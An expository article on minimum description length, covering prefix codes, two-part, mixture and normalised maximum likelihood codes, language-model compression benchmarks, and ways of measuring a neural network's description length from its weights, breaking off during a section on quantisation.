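# Minimum description length as a measure of the complexity of generative models, and whether it predicts generalisation

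## Code lengths, generative models and what it means for them to generalise

Minimum description length (MDL) is a method for choosing between explanations of data. For each explanation, it adds the number of bits needed to describe the explanation to the number needed to encode the data with its help, then chooses the explanation with the smallest total. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, and statisticians used it to decide, for example, how many terms a regression curve should have. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, including generative models, which define a probability distribution over data such as text or images and can produce new samples from it.

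The method rests on the idea that any regularity in data can be used to describe the data more briefly. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 2,500 times, so a single line of code can print it. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can reproduce it. The third looks random at a glance but has about four 0s for every 1, so it can be compressed somewhat. Calculating how much requires a link between probability and code length.

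### From a probability to a code length

A code gives each possible outcome its own string of bits. MDL uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each codeword in a message ends without separators. Suppose a source emits the letters a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, and their lengths of one, two and two bits equal minus the base-2 logarithms of those probabilities.

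For any probability distribution P, there is a prefix code that uses −log₂ P(x) bits for the outcome x, rounded up to a whole number. The unrounded value is the outcome's code length, and halving a probability adds one bit to it. If the code is designed for the message as a whole, rounding adds less than one bit to the entire message, so writers on MDL ignore it and allow fractional lengths.

A distribution that gives each 1 a probability of one fifth and each 0 a probability of four fifths has a code length of 2.32 bits for a 1 and 0.32 bits for a 0. If the lopsided sequence has 2,000 ones and 8,000 zeros, encoding it this way takes about 7,219 bits, compared with 10,000 for writing out the digits.

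The Kraft inequality also links codes back to probabilities. For any prefix code, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1. Short codewords are therefore limited, and giving one outcome a short codeword leaves fewer for the others. The same holds when the code describes models. Whatever prefix code is used, at most 1,024 models can have descriptions of ten bits or fewer, however many models there are.

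Most data sequences do not compress. Grünwald shows that at most a 2^−k share of all sequences of a given length can shrink by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a run of fair coin tosses is below one in a million. This holds only if one fixes the code before seeing the data. Otherwise, one could devise a code that represents the observed sequence by the single digit 1, and the resulting length of one bit would be meaningless.

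The KL divergence between two distributions is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from one with a code built for the other. A language model's training loss is the average of minus the log of the probability the model gave to each next token (a word or a piece of one). Apart from the base of the logarithm, this loss is a code length per token, so predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well.

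### The main kinds of generative model

Any model that assigns probabilities to data is also a code for that data. *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (Chen, 2025) compares the main kinds, which differ in how easily one can compute the probability. An autoregressive model, the kind behind most large language models, predicts each element from the elements before it, and the product of the predicted probabilities is the exact probability of the whole. A normalising flow transforms simple random noise through a chain of invertible functions, which also yields an exact probability.

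The other three are harder to use as codes. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has one network that turns hidden random variables into data and another that estimates which hidden variables lie behind a given example. Its training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the data because the exact value is too hard to compute. A diffusion model learns to reverse, step by step, a process that gradually turns data into noise, and is commonly trained with a similar bound. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns noise into samples, against a second network that learns to distinguish those samples from real data. It does not produce an explicit probability at any stage.

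As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, "model" in the MDL literature refers to a family of distributions, such as those given by every setting of a network's weights. In machine learning it usually means one member of the family, the network with its weights filled in. A single distribution determines a code, but getting a code from a family takes further work.

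### The shortest program, and Rissanen's substitute for it

The model must also be described in some language, and the most general choice is a programming language. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968; first published in Russian in 1965) defined the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently, but it became known as Kolmogorov complexity.

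The complexity of an object depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Any program in language A becomes a program in language B when an A-interpreter written in B is placed in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on what the program prints. So an object's complexities in the two languages can never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, however long the object is. Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable languages would disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be almost the same in any of them. But a constant of that size can decide the result for a short string, or for two models whose descriptions differ by fifty bits, which is why people complain that MDL is arbitrary.

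A worse problem is that no procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity in general. Running every program in order of length until one prints the string does not work, because some programs never stop and there is no general method for recognising which. The length of any program that prints the string is an upper limit on the string's complexity, but there is no general way to prove that no shorter program exists.

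Rissanen's step was to give up the shortest program and keep the rest. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, started from the fact that the number of digits it takes to write down a time series depends on the model one assumes to have generated it. One can therefore choose a limited set of models and a computable code for stating them, and look for the model that makes the total shortest. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, credit this paper with both the name MDL and the two-part code, which states the model first and the data second. Its length is the sum

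L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits that state the model M, and L(D | M) is the code length of the data D under that model, −log₂ P(D | M). Ten years earlier Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, had founded the closely related method of minimum message length by proposing that the best way to sort objects into classes is the one that allows the briefest record of all their measurements, including the description of the classes.

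The lopsided sequence shows the sum at work. Here are three candidate models for it, leaving out the bit or two it takes to say which of the three one has chosen:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Biased coin, bias stated to the nearest hundredth | 6.7 | 7,219 | about 7,226 |
| A verbatim copy of the sequence | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

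The biased coin easily gives the shortest total. The verbatim copy fits perfectly but saves nothing overall, because every bit it saves on the data is added to the description of the model. The total can also be shorter for a model that fits slightly worse. If 1,000 tosses give 510 heads, a coin with a bias of 0.51 encodes them in about 0.3 fewer bits than a fair coin, but stating the bias takes 6.7 bits, so the fair coin gives the shorter total.

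Grünwald acknowledges that, under this restriction, some regular sequences cannot be compressed. For example, a code based only on biased coins cannot compress the binary digits of π, although a short program can print any number of them.

### Three things people call generalisation

In the oldest sense, a model generalises if its loss on new data from the same source is about the same as its loss on the training data. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two losses. Grünwald gives the example of a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points, which passes through every point and then typically predicts the next ones very badly. A small gap is of little value by itself, because a model that gives every string of a certain length the same probability has no gap and has learned nothing. The goal is usually a low loss on new data, and the gap matters because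 it measures how reliable the training loss is as a guide to the loss on new data.

For generative models, people often use "generalise" to mean instead that the samples are new. The opposite is memorisation, the reproduction of particular training examples, and *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) reports that a prominent definition for language models is verbatim output of training text. The two senses of generalisation can diverge in a way that has no counterpart in classification. A classifier can reach zero training loss and still work well on new cases. But Maillard and Goldt (2026) observe in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* that a generative model with zero training loss typically returns its training examples or slight variations on them. In a diffusion model, this happens because the function that exactly minimises the training objective is the ideal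 denoiser for the training set itself, and generating with it leads back to the nearest training image.

A good test loss does not rule out copying either. Take an excellent model of photographs and alter it so that half the time it returns a random training image. The probability it gives to any new photograph falls by half at most, which adds one bit to a code length that may run to many thousands. The test loss hardly moves, and half the output consists of copies. (The training loss does give the alteration away, since the training images have become very cheap to encode.)

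New samples are not necessarily good either. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, analyse a simplified diffusion model, equivalent to a very wide network whose weights barely move in training. They prove that its training loss can fall to zero without the model reproducing any training samples. But by then the model has lost the structure of the data, and on fresh inputs it behaves as if the data were pure noise.

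For a better test of novelty, Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two diffusion models in 2024 on separate sets of face photographs and started both from the same noise. When the sets were small, each model returned its own training images, but when they were large, the two models produced nearly the same new image. Maillard and Goldt show, in a linear model that they can solve exactly, that such agreement can arise before either model has learned the most important direction of variation in the data, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that both have found the true distribution.

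Generalisation can also mean performing well on data unlike the training data, as when a model of English prose is given legal Latin or a model of daylight photographs is given X-rays. Arguments from coding do not cover this case. Grünwald's claims about prediction concern future data "coming from the same source", and a short description can easily exploit a regularity that holds only in that source. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the rule "cows stand on grass" is short and useful for those photographs but fails for a photograph of a cow on a beach.

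### Three things people call complexity

"Complexity" also has several meanings. It can refer to the length of a description under a stated code, the number of adjustable parameters, or the time a computation takes.

Parameter count is the easiest measure of complexity to look up, but it is a poor stand-in for description length. One parameter written to a million binary digits can hold a million bits. Conversely, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, point out that a network with billions of parameters must be highly compressible if it has trained on only a few examples, because one could describe it by giving the training program, the random seed and those examples. They also find that, at a fixed loss, larger models compress to much smaller sizes than small ones do, so ranking models by parameter count can give the opposite order to ranking them by description length.

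Kolmogorov's definition of complexity counts the length of a program but not its running time. He named this as its main disadvantage, since some objects have a very short program that would take an absurdly long time to produce them. Measures that count both length and running time try to fix this.

### Does the shorter description do better?

The question is whether, of two generative models trained on the same data, the one with the shorter description does better on new data. "Better" here mainly means a lower loss on new data from the same source. A low loss does not show whether a model copies its training data or how well it handles unfamiliar data.

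"Shorter description" also needs a definition. The claim is plausible if the phrase refers to the whole sum, or to L(M) when comparing models that fit the training data equally well. It is false for L(M) alone, because the fair coin in the table has the shortest description of the three models but predicts the lopsided source worse than the biased coin does. For the first two readings, the Kraft inequality gives a reason to expect better generalisation, because it allows only a few models to have short descriptions. If one of those few fits a large body of data, the fit is unlikely to be luck. Qiu and colleagues argue similarly that a model that yields a short code for its training data must have found regularities, and that regularities carry over to new data.

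Yang and colleagues nonetheless say it is debated whether this kind of reasoning holds for neural networks with enough capacity to memorise their whole training sets. Much of the difficulty is that L(M) depends on the code one chooses for the network, and an inefficient code can make a simple network look complex.

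## Setting up a comparison: what to encode and which code to use

Two description lengths are comparable only if they come from the same set-up. Before counting any bits, someone comparing two generative models has to fix:

- the dataset, and how much of it each model can look back on at a time;
- the units of the result, since different models cut text into different tokens;
- what the sender and the receiver of the encoded data already have in common, such as a network's architecture, its starting weights or a complete pretrained model;
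- whether the model counts towards the total and, if so, at how many bits per parameter.

Each of these choices can reverse a ranking of models. The next choice is the code for the model itself, which matters a great deal for large models and less for small ones.

### The text and its units

Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ in how much text they put into each token, so losses per token have to be converted to bits per byte of the original text before they can be compared. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) divides the loss by the natural logarithm of 2, which turns it into bits, then multiplies by the number of tokens per byte. The paper's own tokeniser averaged 3.92 bytes per token on web text but only 2.82 on mathematical text. A loss of 2.6 per token would mean 0.96 bits per byte on the web text and 1.33 on the mathematical text.

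Working in bytes puts the scores on one scale, but the tokeniser still affects them, so it is best treated as part of the model. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 100 million bytes of Wikipedia and used them to compress a longer extract. A network with 200,000 parameters compressed the extract to 22.9% of its size when it read single characters and to 19.3% with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. A network with 38 million parameters did better with characters, compressing the extract to 6.4% of its size, compared with 9.0% for the larger vocabulary.

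The amount of earlier text available to the compressor also matters. The general-purpose compressors gzip and LZMA2 compressed the whole extract to 32.3% and 23.0% of its original size. When Delétang and colleagues compressed it in separate 2,048-byte pieces, to match their transformers' context length, the figures rose to 48.1% and 50.0%, so gzip did better than LZMA2.

Language models can change rank in the same way. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) compared how well models compressed scientific papers at every position in the text. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, a recurrent model that carries a running summary of what it has read, was 0.07 percentage points ahead of the similarly sized Qwen3-8B between the first and second kilobyte, but 0.37 points behind between the 16th and 32nd. The length of the test documents would therefore determine which model someone picked.

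Which model compresses best can also depend on the subject matter. In the same benchmark, Gemma-4-31B had the best average over 14 kinds of text, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B compressed mathematics papers to 5.78%, compared with 5.98% for Gemma. Tan and colleagues use only recently published text (from July 2026 in these results) to lower the chance that a model has trained on it, but acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

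### What the sender and the receiver share

Arithmetic coding is the usual way to turn a model into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the slice for the actual symbol, divides that slice in proportion to the probabilities for the second symbol, and continues in the same way for the rest of the sequence.

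Delétang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to between 0 and 0.45. After an A, the model gives the letter I a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. Its width, 0.27, is the product of the two probabilities. After the last letter, the width is the probability of the whole text, and any number inside the interval identifies the text. Writing down such a number takes about −log₂(width) bits, which is the code length.

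The receiver decodes by making the same divisions, which requires exactly the same model. In Grünwald's example, Mr A and Mr B meet to agree on a code and go home, and then A sends B his data as a string of bits. The bit count does not include anything they agreed on at the meeting, so what they agree on there determines what the count measures.

If A and B already share a finished model that was trained on other text, A only has to send the data, and the bit count is that model's test loss in different units. This is a good way to rank finished models, but it measures generalisation directly, so it cannot also serve as the measure of simplicity that is supposed to predict generalisation. If they share only the architecture, A has to send the weights before the data, and the message is a two-part code. If they also share the training program and the random seed, B can train the same network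 on the data that have already arrived, so A never has to send the weights. This is the prequential code, described in its own section below.

The shared knowledge must be the same for every candidate. Suppose one network starts from random weights and another starts from a pretrained model and changes it slightly. If B already has the pretrained model, A can describe the second network by its changes alone, and it may look far simpler than the first. If B doesn't have it, A must also send the whole pretrained model, and the comparison may go the other way. Both comparisons are valid, but anyone who assumes B has the pretrained model has to say so and check that it wasn't trained on the data, since a code is valid only if A and B fix it before seeing the data.

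### Whether to charge for the model

The best-known demonstration of what the last choice does dates from 2023. Delétang and colleagues took enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia from March 2006, and compressed it with several language models. One was Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and another was Meta's Llama 2. They then added the size of each model to the size of its output, at two bytes per parameter:

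| Compressor | Size of the output alone | Output plus model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |

The three neural networks rank in the opposite order, and both large ones rank below gzip. Chinchilla's weights occupy 140 gigabytes, while the data they compress here is only one gigabyte.

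If Chinchilla kept saving 24 percentage points over gzip, the savings would offset the size of its weights after roughly 580 gigabytes of text. It would need about 6.6 terabytes to beat its own 7-billion-parameter version, which compresses the file to 10.2% of its original size, because the larger model saves only 1.9 points more. Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the size of their small transformers. Each amount of data has a best model size, which rises with the amount of data. Beyond that size, extra parameters take up more space than they save.

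Chinchilla's weights hold regularities from a vastly larger body of text than the one gigabyte of Wikipedia it compresses here, yet the table counts all of the weights towards the description length of that small sample. Counting two bytes per weight is also a choice. Delétang and colleagues tried to compress the weights of one of their own transformers with gzip and LZMA2 and saved only about a tenth, but those programs were not designed for weights. So 14,008% is an upper bound on this description length and a poor measure of how simple Chinchilla is.

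Most later measurements leave the model's size out of the total code length. On the July 2026 text, the best of the 80 models that Tan and colleagues tested averaged a compression rate of 6.00%, not counting its parameters. Counting them would have made the exercise pointless, because the test set has at most about 25 million tokens and the model, at two bytes per parameter, is hundreds of times larger. Models with lower rates on technical text also tended to score better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Badger and Neligeorge give 0.54 bits per byte for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3, citing other developers' results on excerpts from a mixed collection called the Pile. These rates are just under 7%, but they were measured on different text, so they do not show that either model is better or worse than the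 ones above.

Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to all 80 models that gives the compression rate in percent as 3.2 × P^(−0.29) + 5.33, where P is the number of parameters in billions. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters lowers the rate by about 0.6 percentage points. At two bytes each, the additional parameters take up 48 gigabytes, so the larger model would give a shorter total description only for more than about eight terabytes of text.

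Some contests include the model's size in the score. The Hutter Prize, for compressing enwik9, adds the size of the compressing program to the size of the archive, and the smallest total wins. Orav and Knoll, in *fx2-cmix*, report a total of 110,793,128 bytes, or 11.1% of the original, of which the program accounts for 441,463. A new winner must improve on that by at least 1%, so the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists the target as 109,685,197 bytes.

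Programs of this kind adjust their predictions as they read the file, so they need to include hardly any weights. *cmix-obias*, a submission built on the same code, includes a small pretrained network whose weights take up only 23,002 bytes. The rules allow an entrant to tune the program to this one file, which gives no unfair advantage because any information about the file stored in the program adds to the program's size, and that size is counted. However, a winning entry may do badly on other text.

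One can also cap the model's size instead of adding it to the total. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest for the lowest loss on held-out web text, in which weights and training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes and training was limited to ten minutes on eight GPUs. *Information Capacity* (2025) measures compression relative to the computation a model needs, so it penalises time rather than length.

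A test of whether simpler models generalise better must add the bits needed to encode the model to those needed to encode the training data with it, then compare the total with the loss on fresh text. The model's bits can be left out when the aim is only to rank finished models on text that none of them has seen, but the resulting figure is not evidence that a model is simple.

### A worked example: how far back should a model look?

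The total description length includes the model, so the model needs its own code. To illustrate the standard codes, suppose a string of 1,000 bits contains 800 ones, and that a one follows 90% of the ones and 40% of the zeros.

The simplest candidate is a fair coin. A biased coin has one parameter, the probability of a one. A first-order Markov chain has two, because that probability depends on the previous bit. A second-order chain has four, one for each possible pair of previous bits (00, 01, 10 and 11), and each further step back doubles the number. Each parameter adds half of log₂ 1,000, or 4.98 bits, to the description length. This total excludes the few bits needed to state the chain's order and its first symbols.

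| Model | Parameters | Bits for the parameters | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Biased coin | 1 | 5.0 | 721.9 | 727 |
| First-order chain | 2 | 10.0 | 569.4 | 579 |
| Second-order chain | 4 | 19.9 | about 568 | 588 |
| Third-order chain | 8 | 39.9 | about 565 | 605 |

The first-order chain's entry in the data column is the sum of the bits for positions after a one and positions after a zero. After a one, encoding another one takes 0.15 bits and encoding a zero takes 3.32 bits, for an average of 0.469 bits over 800 positions, or 375 bits in total. After a zero, the next bit is close to a coin toss and takes 0.971 bits on average, or 194 bits for the 200 positions.

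Moving from the biased coin to the first-order chain adds 5 bits to the description of the parameters and shortens the encoded data by about 152 bits. Moving on to the second order adds another 10 bits and saves between one and two. The figures for the higher orders assume that each bit from the source depends only on the one before it. The extra parameters can then fit only accidents in this particular string, and each shortens the data by about 0.7 bits on average, whatever the length of the string. This is less than the 5 bits needed to encode each parameter, so the higher orders give a longer total description.

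If we didn't count the bits needed to describe the model, nothing would limit the order of a Markov chain, since a longer memory never fits the data worse. Grünwald points out that choosing by fit alone typically selects a chain of order n − 1 for a string of length n, which gives the observed string a probability of 1.

The best order depends on the amount of data as well as on the source. If the source had a faint second-order pattern worth 0.005 bits per symbol, encoding it would save 5 bits in 1,000 symbols, less than the 10 bits needed for the two extra parameters. In 10,000 symbols it would save 50 bits and the parameters would take 13, so the second-order chain would win. Choosing the first-order chain for the short string therefore doesn't imply that the source is simple, only that 1,000 symbols are too few for the faint pattern to be worth describing.

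### Why half of log n

The most obvious way to encode a parameter is to give the exact count behind it. The number of ones in 1,000 bits is between 0 and 1,000, so encoding it takes log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. Grünwald's tutorial starts with this code and then shows that it is more precise than necessary.

A source that produces ones 80% of the time will produce somewhere around 787 to 813 of them in a typical run of 1,000, so the data cannot pin the probability down to much better than 0.013. Getting it wrong by that amount lengthens the data by only 0.7 bits. It is enough to choose the parameter from a grid whose points lie about 1/√n apart. There are about √n such points, and naming one takes log₂ √n, which is half of log₂ n. (The biased coin in the previous section, with its bias stated to the nearest hundredth for 10,000 digits, already followed this rule.)

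With 10 bits per parameter instead of 5, the totals in the table would rise to about 732, 589 and 608 for the biased coin and the first two chains. Their order would stay the same, but the ranking could change if the totals were closer. For example, two extra parameters that shorten the encoded data by 15 bits reduce the total length at 5 bits each but increase it at 10.

For a model with k parameters, the finer calculation gives the description length

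−log₂ P(D | best-fitting parameters) + (k/2) log₂ n,

plus a term that does not grow with n. Rissanen arrived at this in his 1978 paper. In the same year Gideon Schwarz derived the same expression from an approximation to Bayesian model comparison, and statisticians know it as the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. They usually write it as k ln n − 2 ln P, which is the same quantity multiplied by a constant.

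Because of this coincidence, people sometimes say that MDL and BIC are the same. Grünwald calls this wrong but understandable, since Rissanen himself called the formula the "MDL criterion". The formula drops the term that does not grow with n, and on small samples that term can determine which model is chosen. The formula also holds only when k stays fixed as n grows.

BIC can be badly wrong when a model has many parameters relative to the data. A tenth-order chain has 1,024 parameters, and BIC assigns them about 5,100 bits, five times the length of the 1,000-bit string. Most of the 1,024 contexts would occur once or not at all in that string, and a parameter for a context that never occurs needs no bits. Modern neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, and the formula is of no use for them.

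### The mixture code

A two-part code wastes some bits even with a well-chosen grid. The sender could state a bias of 0.80 and then encode the string, or state 0.81 and encode the same string in slightly more bits. Both messages decode to the same string, so the longer one takes up a codeword that could have encoded other data.

The Bayesian mixture code removes the duplication. It gives every member of the family a weight, the weights adding up to 1, and uses the weighted average of the probabilities that the members give to the data:

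P_mix(D) = Σ w(θ) P(D | θ),

where θ stands for a setting of the parameters and w(θ) for its weight (with continuous parameters, the sum becomes an integral). The sender never names a θ. Since a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, the mixture code is never longer than a two-part code that uses the same weights, and it is shorter as soon as more than one θ gives the data some probability.

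For the biased coin with all biases weighted equally, the code length can be calculated exactly. Every number of ones from 0 to 1,000 is equally probable, and so is every arrangement of a given number of ones. Encoding a string with 800 ones therefore takes log₂ 1,001 bits for the count, plus log₂ of the number of ways to arrange 800 ones among 1,000 places. The total is 726.9 bits, 5.0 more than under the best-fitting coin.

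The same code can also be written as a rule for predicting each bit from the ones before it. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is the number of 1s so far plus 1, divided by the number of bits so far plus 2. Multiplying the probabilities the rule assigns to the bits that actually occur gives exactly the mixture's probability for the string, so computing it requires only a running count, not a sum over all possible coins.

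The mixture's weights still matter. If all 1,000 bits were ones, the best-fitting coin would need no bits and the equally weighted mixture would need 10. A code's regret is the number of extra bits it uses compared with the best member of the family, chosen in hindsight. The equally weighted mixture has a regret of 10 bits on this string and 5 on the other, which raises the question of whether some code minimises the worst-case regret.

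### Normalised maximum likelihood and parametric complexity

The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code is the one that does. Yuri Shtarkov found it in 1987, and Rissanen brought it into MDL in 1996. Its construction is easiest to follow for two coin tosses. For each possible outcome, take the coin that fits it best and note the probability which that coin gives it:

| Outcome | Best-fitting coin | Its probability for the outcome | Divided by 2.5 |
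|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | never a one | 1 | 0.4 |
| 11 | always a one | 1 | 0.4 |
| 01 | fair | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | fair | 1/4 | 0.1 |

The third column is not a probability distribution, since it adds up to 2.5. The total exceeds 1 because we fit a separate coin to each outcome after seeing it. Dividing each entry by 2.5 gives the NML distribution, whose code uses log₂ 2.5, or 1.32, more bits than the best-fitting coin on every outcome. No code has a lower worst-case regret, because any other distribution must give at least one outcome a lower probability than NML does, and its regret on that outcome is higher.

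The logarithm of the sum is the parametric complexity of the family:

log₂ Σ P(x | best-fitting parameters for x),

where the sum runs over every dataset x of the given size. The more datasets a family can fit well, the larger it is. For 1,000 tosses there are 2^1,000 strings, but only the number of ones affects the fit, so the sum has 1,001 different terms to work out. It comes to about 40, which makes the parametric complexity of the biased coin about 5.3 bits. One can read the 40 as the number of biases that 1,000 tosses can tell apart.

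For larger samples there is an approximation, which for the biased coin is ½ log₂ n + ½ log₂ (π/2), or 4.98 + 0.33 bits in this case. (Grünwald's tutorial prints ½ log₂ n − 2.67 instead. It uses θ(1 − θ) where the formula needs the reciprocal, and anyone who takes the printed figure will make the coin look 3 bits simpler than it is.)

NML thus encodes the 1,000-bit string in 727.2 bits, against 726.9 for the mixture. On the string of all ones, the mixture's code is nearly 5 bits longer than NML's. Giving more weight to coins whose probability of a one is near 0 or 1, using a formula known as Jeffreys' prior, makes the mixture's code lengths almost the same as NML's. The prediction rule then adds a half instead of 1 to the number of ones, and 1 instead of 2 to the number of bits.

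These differences hardly matter for one coin, but they start to matter between families that have the same number of parameters and different functional forms. Grünwald recounts an experiment on two rival laws for how bright a light seems at a given intensity, each with two parameters. Stevens' law makes brightness a power of intensity, and Fechner's makes it a logarithm. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law, and Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of them. BIC penalises both laws equally, so it would wrongly choose Stevens' law for all of that 67%. Stevens' law has a larger parametric complexity because it can fit more patterns, so NML selects Fechner's law when the two fit equally well.

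### Where the ideal code breaks down

The sum behind parametric complexity can be infinite, even for a model as common as the bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. The mean can lie anywhere on the number line, which is infinitely long, and every position adds the same amount to the sum.

If we know that the average of the data lies between −K and K, the complexity is finite again, and each doubling of K adds one bit. The sender can therefore state a rough value for K and use NML within that range, which makes the message slightly longer. *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2007) has a chapter on such repairs, including normalising a second time and conditioning on the first few observations. All of them work, but they bring back a little of the arbitrariness that NML was meant to remove, because some values of the mean get slightly shorter codes than others.

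Parametric complexity is hard to compute for large models. It was easy for the biased coin only because a thousand-bit string affects the fit through a single number, the count of ones. A neural network has no such summary of its data, so computing its parametric complexity for even a short text would mean training it afresh on every possible text of that length and adding up the probability each trained network assigns to the text it was trained on.

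Training does not reliably find the best-fitting weights either. For simpler models whose best fit is hard to find, Grünwald argues that the sum should use the fit that the fitting procedure reaches, which makes the complexity smaller. This is sensible, since a network that could fit anything but never does so in training is less likely to overfit, though it doesn't make the sum any easier to compute.

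Unlimited computing power would not make the original definition useful for a network large enough to memorise its data. Suppose that, for every string of 1,000 bits, some setting of the weights gives that string a probability of 1. Every term in the sum is then 1, the sum is 2^1,000, and the parametric complexity is 1,000 bits. Because NML treats all settings of the weights alike, it gives every string a code of 1,000 bits and compresses none of them, even if the network has found an excellent description of the data.

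To be useful for such a family, a code has to favour some settings of the weights over others. One way is to write down the weights themselves in a code that describes some networks in fewer bits than others. This is the two-part approach again, with billions of parameters instead of four.

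## Measuring a neural network's description length from its weights

The simplest way to send a network is to send every weight as the computer stores it, often in 32 bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, use the example of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. The sender and the receiver both have the photographs, so only the labels need sending. Without a model, this takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits per label and 166,000 bits in all. The weights of a network with a million parameters take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many, and the sender must still encode the labels.

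This number is useless for comparing models because it depends only on the parameter count. The same network takes 32 million bits before training, after training, and after training on random labels.

Some of those bits are easy to remove. Developers usually store large language models at 16 bits per weight, but *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) estimates that each weight carries only 11 to 12 bits of information, in models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Most of the excess is in the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale. The exponent takes up eight bits, and *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) estimates that it carries two or three bits of information. A perfect lossless code would therefore shrink the file by only a quarter to a third, far less than needed.

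Any bigger saving requires sending a slightly different network, which is valid as long as the sender encodes the data with the network the receiver gets. If the altered network predicts worse, L(D | M) grows, and the total description gets shorter only if L(M) shrinks by more.

### Sending fewer numbers

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, usually the smallest, and often retrains the others to recover the lost accuracy. The sender transmits the surviving values and a list of their positions, which can take almost as many bits as the values. Suppose a network of a million weights keeps one in ten. There are about 2^469,000 ways to choose the survivors, so the list takes about 469,000 bits. At five bits each, the 100,000 surviving values take another 500,000. The total of 969,000 bits is far below the 32 million needed to send every weight at 32 bits, but it is still almost six times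 what the CIFAR-10 training labels take without a model.

Low-rank methods replace a matrix of weights with a product of smaller matrices. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers, while a rank-50 approximation needs 50 columns, 50 rows and 50 scaling factors, or 100,050 numbers. Each number has a fixed place, so the description doesn't need a list of positions. The approximation keeps only the 50 strongest directions of the matrix, and losing the rest makes the network's predictions worse.

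Both methods start from a finished network. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, restricted the training instead. They drew random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with one row per weight and only d columns, froze both, and trained a list w of d numbers, so that the network's weights were always

θ = θ₀ + Pw.

The receiver can regenerate θ₀ and P from two random seeds, so the sender transmits the seeds and the d numbers in w. Li and colleagues raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of a normally trained one, and they call that value the intrinsic dimension of the problem. The intrinsic dimension was about 750 for a network with 199,210 weights that classifies MNIST handwritten digits. At 32 bits each, the 750 numbers take about 24,000 bits, compared with 6.4 million for the full set of weights.

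Blier and Ollivier collected published results for all these approaches. The table gives the bits for the weights alone:

| Code | MNIST, bits | MNIST, test accuracy | CIFAR-10, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels written out, no model | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 |
| 32 bits per weight | 8.6 million | 98.4% | 428 million |
| Compressed networks | 400,000 | 98.4% | 14 million |
| Random subspace | 9,280 | 90% | 92,800 |

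Practical compression does not reduce accuracy on MNIST, but the compressed weights still take up twice as much space as the labels. The random subspace code is the only one here that is shorter than the labels written out directly, but its figures leave out the bits needed to encode the labels with the network, because Li and colleagues did not publish the training loss.

Those missing bits, which correct the network's mistakes, can make up most of the total. If a network gets 90% of the digits right and is equally confident in every answer, encoding the labels given its predictions takes 0.79 bits per label. For MNIST's 60,000 labels that comes to about 47,000 bits, five times the 9,280 for the weights. The total would still be less than a third of 199,000 bits.

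At least the subspace code does not compress random labels. When Li and colleagues shuffled the MNIST labels, so that a network could only memorise them, the intrinsic dimension rose from 750 to 190,000. That is 3.8 numbers per label, or 122 bits at 32 bits per number, whereas writing out a label takes only 3.32 bits.

### Sending coarser numbers

Quantisation keeps all the weights but encodes each one less precisely. The sender and receiver share a short list of allowed values. The sender rounds each weight to the nearest value on the list, and the message records which value each weight got. If some values are more common than others, arithmetic coding uses fewer bits for the common ones.

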